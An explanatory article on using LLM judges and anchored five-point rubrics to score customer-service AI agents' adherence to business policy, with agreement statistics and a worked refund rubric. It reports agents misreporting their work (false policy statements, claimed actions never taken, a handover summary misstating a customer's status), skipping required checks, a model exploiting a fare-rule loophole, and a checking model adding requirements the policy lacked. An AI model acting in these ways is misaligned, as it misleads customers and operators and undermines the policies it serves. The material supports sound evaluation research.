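# Scoring AI agents' use of business policy on anchored five-point rubrics with an LLM judge

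## Agents, written policies and graded scoring

In customer service, an AI agent is a language model that handles a case by talking to a customer and calling software tools, for example to look up an order, check a delivery date or issue a refund. The company that runs the agent gives it a business policy, a set of written rules on what it may, must and must not do. A common way to check whether the agent applies those rules correctly is to have a second language model, the judge, read the full record of a case and give a score from 1 to 5. The scale is anchored if the scoring instructions describe the behaviour that earns each score.

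*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five such agents already serving customers at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. They handle matters such as card deliveries and debts. Human support staff usually follow standard operating procedures, which the Nubank team rewrote as ordered steps for the agents. When a card has not arrived, for example, the agent greets the customer, fetches the delivery data, asks questions suited to the type of address and offers a new card if the problem remains. The team notes that one wrong action in banking can lose a significant sum.

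The transcript of a case records every message, tool call and tool result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the case ends. An agent may finish by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

### A return of opened headphones

For example, a shop's policy might let customers return electronics within 30 days of delivery. If the customer has opened the item, the shop keeps 15% of the price. The agent must verify the customer's identity before any refund, and only a supervisor may grant an exception.

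A customer asks on day 22 to return $200 headphones that she has opened. She is within the return window and the fee is $30, so the agent should verify her identity and refund $170. In a good transcript, the agent confirms her identity, looks up the order to check the date and price, explains the fee, and then makes a refund call for $170.

The agent can get this wrong in many ways. It might refund the full $200 or refuse the return. It might waive the fee because the customer complains, when it should have passed her request to a supervisor. Or it might refund the correct $170 without checking the customer's identity.

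A rubric, the written scoring instructions, usually splits an agent's conduct into dimensions that are scored separately, such as correctness of the decision and completion of required checks. Each score on a dimension has an anchor, a description of the conduct that earns it. For required checks, a 5 might go to an agent that completed the identity check before issuing any refund, a 3 to an agent that ran the check only afterwards, and a 1 to an agent that issued the refund and never ran it. Without anchors, each scorer has to decide independently what a 3 means. Psychologists devised anchored scales for rating human workers decades before language models were used as judges.

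Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, describe an example from Dialpad, a business communications company. They mined workflows from about 350,000 real support transcripts, built 500 test scenarios from them, ran 17 models as agents, and had five judges score every conversation. The judges were two open-weight models (Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5. Each judge gave 1-to-5 scores for workflow adherence, tool-use correctness, guardrail compliance, communication quality and resolution efficiency. The paper names these dimensions and the range where it defines its metrics, and puts the wording of the judge's instructions in an appendix. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) uses the same five ratings and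 gives its judge the agent's instructions, the policies, the conversation and the log of tool calls.

### Why a language model does the scoring

Benchmarks can often score agents without an LLM judge. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a language model plays the customer, following instructions hidden from the agent, while the agent works with a policy document and a set of tools. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's or airline's database with the one correct final state, which the researchers annotated in advance. It also checks that the agent's replies contain any facts the customer needed. The agent earns 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

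This works because the team removed every ambiguity it could find. If a customer's instructions didn't specify a payment method, two correct runs could leave the database in different states, so the team rewrote the instructions until only one outcome was possible, running each retail task more than 40 times in the process. The headphones case would suit this method well because the correct final state holds one return and one refund of $170, and no one has to read the conversation to confirm it.

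But an agent that refunds $170 without checking the customer's identity leaves the same final state as an agent that checked. Yao and colleagues concede this, giving the example of an agent that issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports real cases of the same kind from τ-bench's retail tasks. In one, the agent authenticated the customer, obtained confirmation and made all three requested changes correctly, so it passed the database check. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, was giving pass/fail verdicts and failed the agent for repeatedly sending a message and a tool call in the same turn, which the written policy forbids. This breach may not have mattered to the customer, and it left no trace in the final database.

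Code can find some of what the database misses by searching the transcript. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent requires a call to an identity tool, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation message, and uses a language model to assess, for example, whether the agent explained the resolution clearly. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for regulated customer service, likewise uses a program to check the final business records, and both fixed rules and a judge to assess the process. Fixed rules can assess only a limited part of an agent's behavior, however. Laskar and colleagues' rule-based checker confirms that the agent called the necessary tools, recovered from any call to a tool it did not have, and ended the conversation. It cannot determine whether a refusal or a transfer to a human was appropriate. One agent passed this checker 86.8% of the time but passed under the five judges only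 10.8% of the time on average.

A more basic problem in a live service is that nobody has annotated the correct answers. No file states that $170 is correct for the customer with the headphones. The agent has to work that out, and checking its answer means working it out again. Yao and colleagues note that agents outside a benchmark often need human evaluation, with end users judging whether the problem was solved and domain experts judging whether the agent followed the rules. But people cannot review every conversation. Trained reviewers in contact centres have traditionally audited less than 5% of calls, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026). An LLM judge can read them all, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes applying a judge to transcripts without any reference answer as common practice.

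Some cases have no single right answer to annotate. For *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) searched Amazon's public return policy for clauses that reasonable people read differently, such as the condition that a returned item be "unused". They built 40 return requests that depend on these clauses. Each request has at least two defensible outcomes, so checking for a match with one final database would fail agents that chose another defensible reading. Instead, a judge scored the conversations, mostly from 1 to 5, on questions such as how well the policy text supported the agent's decision. The shop's own policy has a similar clause, which leaves unclear whether a customer has "opened" her headphones if she broke the seal on the box but never lifted them out.

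Anthropic describes scoring by code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid solution takes an unexpected form. Scoring by a language model, in its account, is flexible and captures nuance, but is more expensive than code, varies from run to run, and needs calibration against people. It treats human experts as the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive. Companies therefore tend to have people score a small sample, compare the judge's scores with theirs, and rely on the judge for the rest.

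### What the numbers mean

The five scores are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but the distances between them are undefined. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024) call the numbers on such a scale "merely labels" in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*. Suppose that for correctness of the decision the shop gives a 5 for refunding $170 and a 4 for refunding $170 after first misquoting the fee. It gives a 2 for refunding the full $200, and a 1 for refunding $200 on day 90, when the customer was owed nothing. The difference between a 5 and a 4 is a moment's confusion, while going from a 2 to a 1 raises the shop's loss from $30 to $200.

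Average scores hide how an agent's results vary across cases. An agent that scores 3 on every case and one that scores 5 on half its cases and 1 on the other half both average 3.0, but few businesses would consider them equally good. Researchers still report averages. Laskar and colleagues, for instance, report a mean guardrail compliance of 4.68 for GPT-5.4. Such averages make it easy to rank models, but they treat every step on the scale as equally large.

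A judge's consistency is easy to confuse with its validity. A judge is consistent if it gives the same transcript the same score twice, and valid if its scores track what they should, here the agent's use of the policy. A judge that gives every transcript a 4 is consistent, but its scores are useless because they don't distinguish good use of the policy from bad. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that has only consistency to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading.

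Chen and colleagues test validity with two conditions: a judge's verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and it must change when a small edit alters that quality. In the headphones example, rewording the agent's greeting should not affect the score for required checks, while deleting the identity check should lower it. They also prove that meeting either condition implies nothing about the other, so a judge can pass every stability test and still fail to lower the score when the identity check is missing. Their own experiments involved a very different task from handling refunds, judging whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Seven judges held steady on about 95% of harmless edits but responded to only about 32% of the edits that mattered.

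*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) connects this to two kinds of error in measurement theory. Random errors scatter the scores from run to run and make a judge inconsistent. Systematic errors push the scores the same way every time and damage validity. Averaging five runs of the judge will shrink random error, but if the judge always overlooks the fee on opened items, it will approve the $200 refund in all five runs.

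### Measuring agreement with people

To look for systematic errors, researchers have human graders score the same transcripts and compare their scores with the judge's. Graders can be wrong too, so agreement with them is evidence of validity, not proof. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of cases on which judge and grader give the same score, but it can mislead badly when most cases fall into one group. Suppose graders find that 90 of 100 cases comply with the policy. A judge that always answers "compliant" agrees with them 90% of the time but catches none of the violations. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns of this problem in safety evaluations, where group sizes are often very unequal.

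Cohen's kappa corrects for it. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement to expect if judge and grader answered independently, each keeping their own overall rates. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the judge that always answers "compliant", chance agreement with the graders is 1 × 0.9 on "compliant" and 0 × 0.1 on "violation", so total chance agreement, p_e, is 0.9. Observed agreement, p_o, is also 0.9, so kappa is 0.

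Another judge might catch 9 of the 10 violations and wrongly flag 9 of the 90 compliant cases. It would also agree with the graders on 90 of the 100 cases, but its kappa would be 0.59. Real judges show similar gaps between agreement and kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, and found exact agreement 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa.

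Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on the mix of cases. If the working judge still catches 90% of violations and flags 10% of compliant cases, its kappa rises to 0.80 when half the cases are violations and falls to 0.24 when only 2% are. Exact agreement is 90% in both. *AdversaBench* (2026) traces this paradox of high agreement and low kappa to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. *Balanced Accuracy* argues that kappa is the wrong tool for choosing a judge when the true answers are known. In policy scoring they often aren't known, and the graders' scores are usually the closest substitute. Kappa's sensitivity to the mix is still a good reason not to compare kappas from two services with very different violation rates.

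With five scores, there are more ways to disagree. Suppose graders award 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and the judge always gives one point more. Exact agreement is 0%, but adjacent agreement, the share of cases on which the two scores differ by at most one point, is 100%. The correlation is 1 because the judge's scores keep the same order and spacing as the graders'. Signed bias, the judge's average score minus the graders' average, is +1, which means the judge is lenient; a severe judge would have a negative bias. These differing results support Stemler's argument in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability* (2004) that treating agreement between raters as a single thing is imprecise at best.

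Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps between scores more heavily. The usual version has quadratic weights, so gaps of one, two and three points get penalties of 1, 4 and 9. In the example every gap is one point, so the average observed penalty is 1. The penalty expected by chance is the average over all 16 pairings of the judge's scores (2, 3, 4, 5) with the graders' scores (1, 2, 3, 4). The squared gaps add up to 56, so that average is 3.5. Weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71.

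The lenient judge never gave the right score, yet its quadratic kappa is 0.71, and much of that value comes from the choice of weights. With linear weights, where the penalty for a two-point gap is only twice that for a one-point gap, the same scores give 0.33. The choice also matters with real data. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation* (2026), patients and a physical therapist rated exercises on five points, and one set of ratings gave 0.58 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic ones. The definition of chance agreement has a smaller effect. Vanbelle and colleagues list several definitions, including one in which each rater chooses every score with equal probability, and with that definition the lenient judge's quadratic kappa would be 0.75.

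Exact and adjacent agreement are not corrected for chance. If two people each pick one of five scores uniformly at random, there are 25 equally likely pairs of scores. The scores match in 5 pairs and are one point apart in another 8. Chance alone therefore produces 20% exact agreement and 52% adjacent agreement, which includes exact matches.

| Measure | Judge always one point above the graders | Two people scoring at random |
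|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 20% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 52% |
| Correlation | 1 | 0 |
| Signed bias | +1 | 0 |
| Kappa, unweighted | −0.23 | 0 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 | 0 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 | 0 |

Borkakoty and colleagues report an adjacent agreement of 84% between their judge and human consensus scores, meaning that the two were within one point of each other 84% of the time. Two raters picking scores uniformly at random on a five-point scale would reach about 52%. Chance agreement is often higher in practice because real scores tend to bunch. For example, two raters who choose between 4 and 5 by tossing a coin would reach 100%.

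A one-point difference can also decide whether a case passes. In the benchmark by Laskar and colleagues, a conversation passes only if it scores at least 4 on both workflow adherence and guardrail compliance, so a 3 on either fails it. With a cut-off of 4 on a single dimension, the graders in the example pass a quarter of the cases, while the lenient judge passes half despite its perfect correlation and perfect adjacent agreement with them.

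## What it means to apply a policy correctly

An agent can follow a policy in one respect and break it in another during the same case. Companies usually want answers to five questions, which a single score can blur together:

- Was the decision right? In the headphones case, this means a refund of $170.
- Did the agent carry out the required steps, such as the identity check?
- Did it describe the policy truthfully? An agent that tells the customer that the shop keeps 15% of every return has misdescribed the policy, even if it goes on to refund the right amount.
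- Did its words match its actions? An agent fails here if it writes that it has refunded $170 but never makes the refund call.
- Was its reasoning sound?

Reasoning is the hardest of these to score. Suppose the policy sets a 15% fee, but the agent calculates it as 10% of the price plus $10 for handling. On $200 headphones both methods give $30, but on a $400 pair the agent would keep $50 instead of $60. Nobody could find the error in the first case unless the transcript recorded the agent's reasoning.

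An agent can also take every required step and still misapply the policy because it reasons badly. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work under long written instructions, describes agents that run a required check and then act against its result. One agent looked up who had sent an approval, concluded that it was the finance controller, and proceeded, even though the facts it had retrieved showed that the sender was a junior analyst. That agent would get full credit for verification on a checklist of completed steps.

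### Outcome and process standards

An outcome standard grades only the final result, as τ-bench's database comparison does. A process standard grades the agent's conduct on the way there, as a rubric dimension for required checks does. Variants of the headphones case show where the two part ways. (For the last one, suppose the shop also exchanges opened electronics for a sealed replacement, free of charge.)

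| What the agent does | Outcome standard | Process standard |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds $170 without an identity check | Pass | Fail |
| Refunds $212.50 because the order system wrongly lists the price as $250 | Fail | Pass |
| Refunds $200, notices the mistake, and corrects it to $170 before closing the case | Pass | Depends on whether corrections count |
| Refuses a return on day 40, leaving the customer angry | Pass | Pass |
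| Exchanges the opened pair for a sealed one, then refunds the sealed pair in full | Depends on whether wording or purpose decides | Pass if each step is checked alone |

The missing identity check is what *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls a near-miss, where the agent skips a required check but still reaches the right result. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks to cancel a flight and says they booked it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. The final database is correct if the customer told the truth, but a customer who lied could have obtained the same refund.

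The team found such cases by turning the written policy into code that guards each state-changing tool call. For every such call in a transcript, their program identifies the facts the guard would need and searches the earlier steps for a lookup that supplied them. Any equivalent lookup counts, so the agent doesn't have to follow one fixed path. Six models each ran 50 airline tasks four times. Near-misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs that changed the database, even when the final state was right. Agents seem to skip required steps much more often than they do them in the wrong order. In *MANTRA* (2026), which tests agents against procedural manuals, missing calls accounted for 76% of failed checks.

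Sometimes the company's software blocks an agent's mistaken action, so the score doesn't reflect the error. *PolicyGuard* (2026) adds a second model that must approve an agent's actions on airline tasks. In one run, the second model accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a $192 fare difference. The booking system rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low, so the database never changed and the task still earned full marks.

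In the case with the wrong price in the order system, by contrast, the agent did everything the policy asked, and the shop still lost $42.50. If the score is meant to assess the agent, the agent should pass unless something in the conversation gave it reason to doubt the price, but if the score is meant to show whether the service pays correct refunds, the case is a failure. A judge that reads only the transcript would see the same false price and approve the refund. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the right decision depends on facts that are in the company's systems but never reach the agent.

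The corrected refund needs a written rule, because careful people disagree about whether it counts as applying the policy correctly. The two graders in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* had to settle this between themselves, and chose to ignore mistakes the agent had corrected by the end. That seems reasonable for a refund the shop can reverse, but not for reading out another customer's address, because no later step can undo that harm.

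A correct refusal is easy to score under either standard, but a judge that treats the customer's mood as a sign of quality will score it wrongly. Borkakoty and colleagues avoid this by scoring how well the policy supports the result separately from how well the result serves the customer. They also found some signs that agents give way to pressure. Simulated customers with highly neurotic or extraverted personalities got results that favoured them slightly more and the company slightly less, though both correlations were weak, at about 0.1.

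A process standard can also be too strict. The checking model in *PolicyGuard* blocked a valid flight change because the customer's reply, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", did not use a particular wording, though the policy didn't require one. In another run, it required a full new offer of insurance after the customer had already declined insurance. A judge that added requirements in this way would fail agents that had followed the policy.

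### Loopholes

The exchange in the last row of the table gets the customer her full $200. The policy allows each step, but together the steps let her avoid the fee on opened items. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, proposed a similar workaround on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets, but it lets any passenger upgrade to a higher cabin, where flight changes are allowed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds*, the model proposed upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flight. The benchmark's expected answer was to refuse the change.

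Anthropic has described this behaviour in different ways. Its launch announcement, quoted in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", and its guide to evaluations describes the result as a better solution for the user. But the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety, treats the behaviour as exploiting a loophole, according to extracts quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*. The card also reports that the model stopped using the loophole when Anthropic's researchers added that the rule was meant to prevent any path to a modification.

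The benchmark doesn't settle whether an agent may upgrade a basic economy booking and then change its flights. Those two steps have counted as a breach, but *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the reference answer takes both in another airline task, number 32 in the version it used. Researchers at the travel technology company Amadeus, who reviewed airline transcripts from the same family of benchmarks, also faulted an agent for telling a customer that basic economy tickets cannot be modified, because it should have mentioned the upgrade exception.

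Checking steps one at a time will not catch a loophole of this kind. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) points out that a workflow can pass every individual check and still violate the policy, because a check of only the current state cannot test a rule that depends on what came before. To mark down the headphones exchange, a judge has to read the whole sequence and know what the fee is for. The shop has to write down the fee's purpose if it wants the judge to take it into account.

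### Corrupt success

The Amadeus review comes from Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, who use the term corrupt success for a run that reaches the benchmark's correct end state through a violation of procedure. To measure it, they used six pass/fail checks, with no 1-to-5 scale. Four concern what they call procedural integrity:

- Policy compliance: did the agent's actions respect the rules? This includes forbidden decisions as well as missing checks.
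- Policy faithfulness: were its statements about the policy true?
- Execution consistency: did it do what it claimed to have done, and report what it did?
- Data faithfulness: did it accurately report the prices, dates and other details that its tools returned?

The other two checks test whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every direct question. A successful run still counts as a success only if it passes all six checks.

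The team tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as agents on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, running each task four times with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 was also the judge. It received the policy, the task's expected answer and the whole transcript, and had to identify the turn at which each violation occurred.

| Agent | Retail: success | Retail: success with no violation | Airline: success | Airline: success with no violation |
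|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the agent and the domain. The checks also changed the ranking. In retail, Mistral beats Kimi when only end states count, but loses to it when violations count too. Reliability fell even more. GPT-5 completed 58% of retail tasks correctly in all four attempts, but only 24% when any attempt with a violation counted as a failure.

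To check the judge's decisions, the researchers read all 131 airline successes that it had flagged and confirmed 124. For GPT-5 they confirmed 30 of 32, and in the other two the judge had wrongly attributed something the simulation did to the agent. The GPT-5 cases contained 37 errors. Thirteen were policy breaches, such as offering compensation that the rules did not permit, and 11 were false statements about the policy. In seven, the agent's claims did not match its tool calls, typically because the customer confirmed an action and the agent never made the call. Four were unanswered questions, and two were wrong data.

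An agent can do harm even when it leaves the database correct. In one GPT-5 case, a customer with a regular account claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. The agent looked up her account, and the tool returned "regular". The agent then passed her to a human colleague with a summary that described her as a Gold member and asked for an exception. The benchmark gave full marks because the agent had made the lookup and changed nothing, but the summary gave the colleague good reason to overpay her. In a Kimi case, the agent booked the right flight but told the customer that it left at 5 p.m. The tool had returned 11 p.m., and the agent had converted the time correctly in its reasoning trace.

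The high confirmation rate means that most of the flagged cases were real. The researchers did not review the airline successes that the judge passed, so we don't know how many violations it missed. "Corrupt" is a broad label that covers both an invented refund rule and a question the agent forgot to answer. This partly explains why these rates are so much higher than the 8% to 17% in *Near-Miss*, which counted only skipped lookups. Cao and colleagues name two further limits. Their checks cannot detect flawed reasoning that happens to produce correct behaviour, and they treat all violations as equally disqualifying.

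Their transcripts also suggest that some of the benchmark's own answers may be wrong. In one, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a customer's flight and then offered to book a new one, which the policy allows. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book. The agent got full marks only because of this accident. If it had made the booking, it would have failed because the database would not have matched the expected state.

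### When a policy has several readings

All of this assumes that the policy supports only one answer, but the Amazon clauses behind DRIP-R can support several. One DRIP-R request involves headphones that a customer opened and tested for about two hours. Whether they are still "unused" depends on whether the word describes the product's condition or what the customer did with it. An agent could defend a full refund, a partial refund or a refusal. Three people marked every plausible outcome for ten DRIP-R tasks. They found three to five per task and disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of the ten.

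Borkakoty and colleagues sort such clauses into five types:

| Type of ambiguity | Clause in Amazon's policy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Products must be in original or unused condition | How much use is too much |
| Semantic ambiguity | A fee may apply if the customer misses the "return by date" | Which event has to happen by that date |
| Incompleteness | Certain luxury items may incur a damage fee of 100% | Which items, and in what circumstances |
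| Coordination ambiguity | Items need tags attached, seals intact and original packaging | Whether one missing element rules out the return or only reduces the refund |
| Missing condition | Customers should not combine items from different orders in one return | What happens if they do |

A decision is correct if it matches the one right answer, and justifiable if the text of the policy supports it. A clear rule supports only one answer, so the justifiable decision is also the correct one. When a rule is vague, several decisions are justifiable and none is uniquely correct.

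Content moderation shows on a large scale what happens when evaluators confuse matching human decisions with applying the rules correctly. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) studied more than 193,000 moderation decisions on Reddit, using a language model to check whether each followed from the written rules. The check had three levels: a rule directly authorises the decision, the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it, or no rule supports it. In one sample, the moderating model disagreed with human moderators 6,760 times. Ordinary scoring would have counted all of these as errors, but the checking model judged the moderating model's decision defensible in 80.6% of them. In about 6% of cases, the moderating model matched the humans but no rule supported the decision. These figures depend on the checking model's reading of the rules, so they are better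 evidence that a gap exists between agreement and correctness than of its exact size.

Correctness can be scored when the policy is clear, the relevant facts are known, and someone has reliably worked out the answer. Benchmarks meet these conditions less often than their pass rates suggest. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) cites earlier work that found flawed and ambiguous tasks in τ-bench. It also observes that the corrected successor, τ³-bench, usually specifies only the final outcome, such as whether the airline should approve a cancellation, and not the steps that should lead to it.

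A judge that has the policy and the facts can score justifiability without an answer key, but the score doesn't show whether similar customers are treated alike. When Borkakoty and colleagues ran the same scenarios three times with the same model, pairs of runs ended in the same result only 29% to 70% of the time, depending on the model (the simulated customer also varied between runs). Of two people with identical headphones, one could therefore get a refund and the other a refusal, and a judge could reasonably give both decisions a high score for justifiability. Checking for equal treatment requires comparing cases with one another as well as with the policy.

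The other remedy is to make the policy clearer. Giving agents a definite reading of each ambiguous clause raised DRIP-R's average policy-adherence score by 0.26 points, and on Reddit more specific rules reduced the share of ambiguous decisions by 10.8 percentage points. O'Herlihy and Català nevertheless defend some vagueness, because it lets moderators deal with situations the rule writers did not foresee, and because very specific rules can create loopholes. For example, an agent found a way round the airline's quite specific rule on basic economy.

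### Ranking the breaches

Suppose one agent refunds the correct $170 without checking the customer's identity, and another checks it but refunds the full $200. Which deserves the lower score?

Neither transcript settles this, and neither does the shop's policy, which only forbids both. The five yes-or-no questions from the start of this section have 32 possible patterns of answers. Some pairs of patterns are easy to order. For example, an agent that skipped the identity check and got the fee wrong did worse than one that only skipped the check. But when two agents fail on different questions, someone has to decide which failure is more serious. Scoring every transcript on a single five-point scale means ranking these pairs too, or treating them as equal. If the rubric doesn't rank breaches, the judge has to improvise a ranking for each case, and the company cannot check whether the judge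 used the same one twice.

One objection is that no neutral ranking exists. A bank might consider a missing identity check an agent's worst error, while a shop selling cheap accessories might care more about refusing a valid return. Even a harmless extra step may matter to some owners and not to others. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents, includes a case in which an agent searches a product catalogue before fetching an item, although its instructions allow only the direct fetch. The agent still returns the correct product description. The workflow's owner decides whether the extra search matters and writes that decision into the test.

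This objection is right about who should rank breaches by seriousness, but the scale still needs a ranking. The company therefore has to supply one before anyone writes the anchors, and a 3 on one company's rubric may mean something quite different from a 3 on another's. The ranking may also have to account for the amount at stake, since skipping the identity check matters less for a $5 refund than for a $5,000 one.

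Scoring dimensions separately removes part of the difficulty, because the judge no longer has to weigh a wrong refund against a skipped check in a single score. The judge must still weigh different errors within a dimension, since a missing identity check and a missing confirmation both count against required checks. Cao and colleagues avoid this comparison by treating every breach as disqualifying, so a wrong departure time counts as much against an agent as an unanswered question. They suggest weighting violations by operational risk as a next step, which would require somebody to set the weights.

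## How the five score levels are written

After a company ranks its breaches, it still has to describe the conduct that earns each score. Psychologists did the same for human employees in the 1950s and 1960s. Their method can be applied fairly well to AI agents, although it is unclear how much the anchors improved supervisors' ratings.

### Behaviourally anchored rating scales

On early appraisal forms, supervisors rated traits such as integrity or leadership by marking a point on a line labelled only with numbers or adjectives. According to the National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), decades of research found these ratings unreliable, too generous and bunched together. Many scholars thought this was because the forms did not explain what each point meant. In 1963 Patricia Cain Smith and L. M. Kendall introduced behaviourally anchored rating scales, which place examples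 of conduct along the line.

The examples come from critical incidents, which are observers' reports of someone doing an important part of a job exceptionally well or badly. John Flanagan described the technique of collecting them in 1954. For the shop, an incident might read: "The customer shouted about the fee, and the agent refunded the full $200 without asking a supervisor."

Turning incidents into a scale usually takes five steps:

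1. People who know the job collect incidents of effective and ineffective conduct.
2. The developers sort similar incidents into groups and define each group as a dimension.
3. A separate group of experts receives the incidents unsorted and assigns each one to a dimension. The developers drop any incident on which too few experts agree, often setting the threshold between 50% and 75%. This step is called retranslation.
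4. Experts rate how effective each remaining incident is, on a scale of five to nine points.
5. The developers drop incidents whose ratings vary widely, for example those with a standard deviation of 1.5 or more, and use the rest as anchors.

Suppose five support managers rate two incidents from 1 to 5. They give 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 to an agent that checks identity only after the refund, and 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 to an agent that waives the $30 fee to calm an angry customer. Both incidents average 3, but the standard deviations are 0.7 and 2.0, so only the first is kept as an anchor for a 3.

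A shop scoring an AI agent can't drop the second incident, because agents will waive fees and the judge will have to score those cases. The managers first have to decide how serious a waived fee is.

Tests of whether anchors improve ratings have had mixed results. In *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974), 30 graduate students rated three professors who had taught them. They used anchored scales, scales for the same dimensions without anchors, and scales for dimensions that the researchers had chosen in advance. In all three formats, the ratings were too lenient and showed a form of halo, in which a rater's general impression of someone influences the separate scores. A 1975 review by Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis concluded that the method's strength may lie mainly in the dimensions it produces, and less in the anchors.

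When 57 trained managers at an aircraft plant rated 376 subordinates in both formats, the anchored ratings showed less leniency and halo, and different raters agreed more. But among 219 technicians in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, anchored scales did no better than simple overall ratings. By 1980 Landy and Farr were arguing that the search for rating errors had reached diminishing returns, and researchers began studying how raters process what they see.

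That later work suggests one reason anchors may have helped less than expected. The National Research Council cites evidence that supervisors remember general impressions, such as how mature or competent someone is. When a form asks about specific behaviour, they may reconstruct it from those impressions. An LLM judge can consult the transcript as it scores, so anchors that refer to specific events could help it more than they helped supervisors, but this needs to be tested in experiments with LLM judges.

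### From the policy to a draft rubric

The shop first splits its policy into clauses that an agent can break one at a time. It also notes the facts a judge would need to check each clause.

| Clause | What the transcript must show |
|---|---|
| Customers may return electronics within 30 days of delivery | Delivery date and date of the request |
| The shop keeps 15% of the price of opened items | Price, and whether the customer opened the item |
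| The agent verifies identity before any refund | Result of the identity check, and whether it came before the refund |
| Only a supervisor may grant an exception | Any approval from a supervisor |

The judge can't reliably apply an anchor that depends on a fact missing from the transcript, so the shop has to add the fact to the record or rewrite the anchor.

Next, the shop ranks the breaches. It decides the worst are paying a refund the policy doesn't allow and paying anyone whose identity the agent hasn't verified. Refusing a valid return is less serious, because the customer can complain and still get her money. Quoting the wrong fee and correcting it before the refund is a minor fault.

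The shop then chooses which dimensions to score. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing and repairing rubrics, merges two criteria only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. By this test, the shop should score the decision, the required checks and the agent's statements separately, because an agent can fail on one and do well on the others.

It is easiest to write levels 5, 3 and 1 first. Level 5 should describe ordinary compliance, because an agent that has done everything the policy asks has earned the top score. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), a benchmark for long office tasks, instructs a judge of AI-made course videos to keep top scores for exceptional work, which makes sense for videos because they can always be better. Level 1 should describe a breach from the top of the shop's list. Level 3 should name a specific event,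 such as a late identity check, because a word like "adequate" leaves the judge to decide what it covers.

The shop can also describe levels 2 and 4, or let the judge use them for conduct that falls between the described levels. Omitting the two descriptions makes the rubric shorter, but each judge then has to decide what lies between a late check and no check at all. Gupta and Chandwani describe all five levels for the course videos and tell the judge "Do NOT interpolate." The shop also describes all five, and for required checks it gives a 2 to an agent that starts to verify the customer but never finishes.

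The draft looks like this:

| Score | Decision | Required checks | Statements to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The case ends as the policy requires, and the agent never promised anything else | The agent verified the customer's identity before it first called the refund tool | Everything the agent said about the rules and its own actions was true |
| 4 | The case ends as the policy requires, after the agent promised something else and corrected itself before acting | The agent called the refund tool too early, but the software blocked the call and no money moved without verification | The agent said something false but corrected it before the case ended |
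| 3 | The case ends as the policy requires, after the agent corrected a refund it had already made | The agent made the refund first and verified identity afterwards | The agent left uncorrected a false statement about a rule that did not affect this return |
| 2 | The customer was owed a refund and got the wrong amount or nothing | The agent made the refund and started to verify identity but never finished | The agent left uncorrected a false statement about this return |
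| 1 | The customer was owed nothing and got a refund | The agent made the refund and never tried to verify identity, or the customer failed the check | The agent claimed an action that it never took, and did not correct the claim |

If two levels fit, the lower one applies. A wrong promise that the agent corrects counts only under Decision, so the agent doesn't lose points twice for one mistake.

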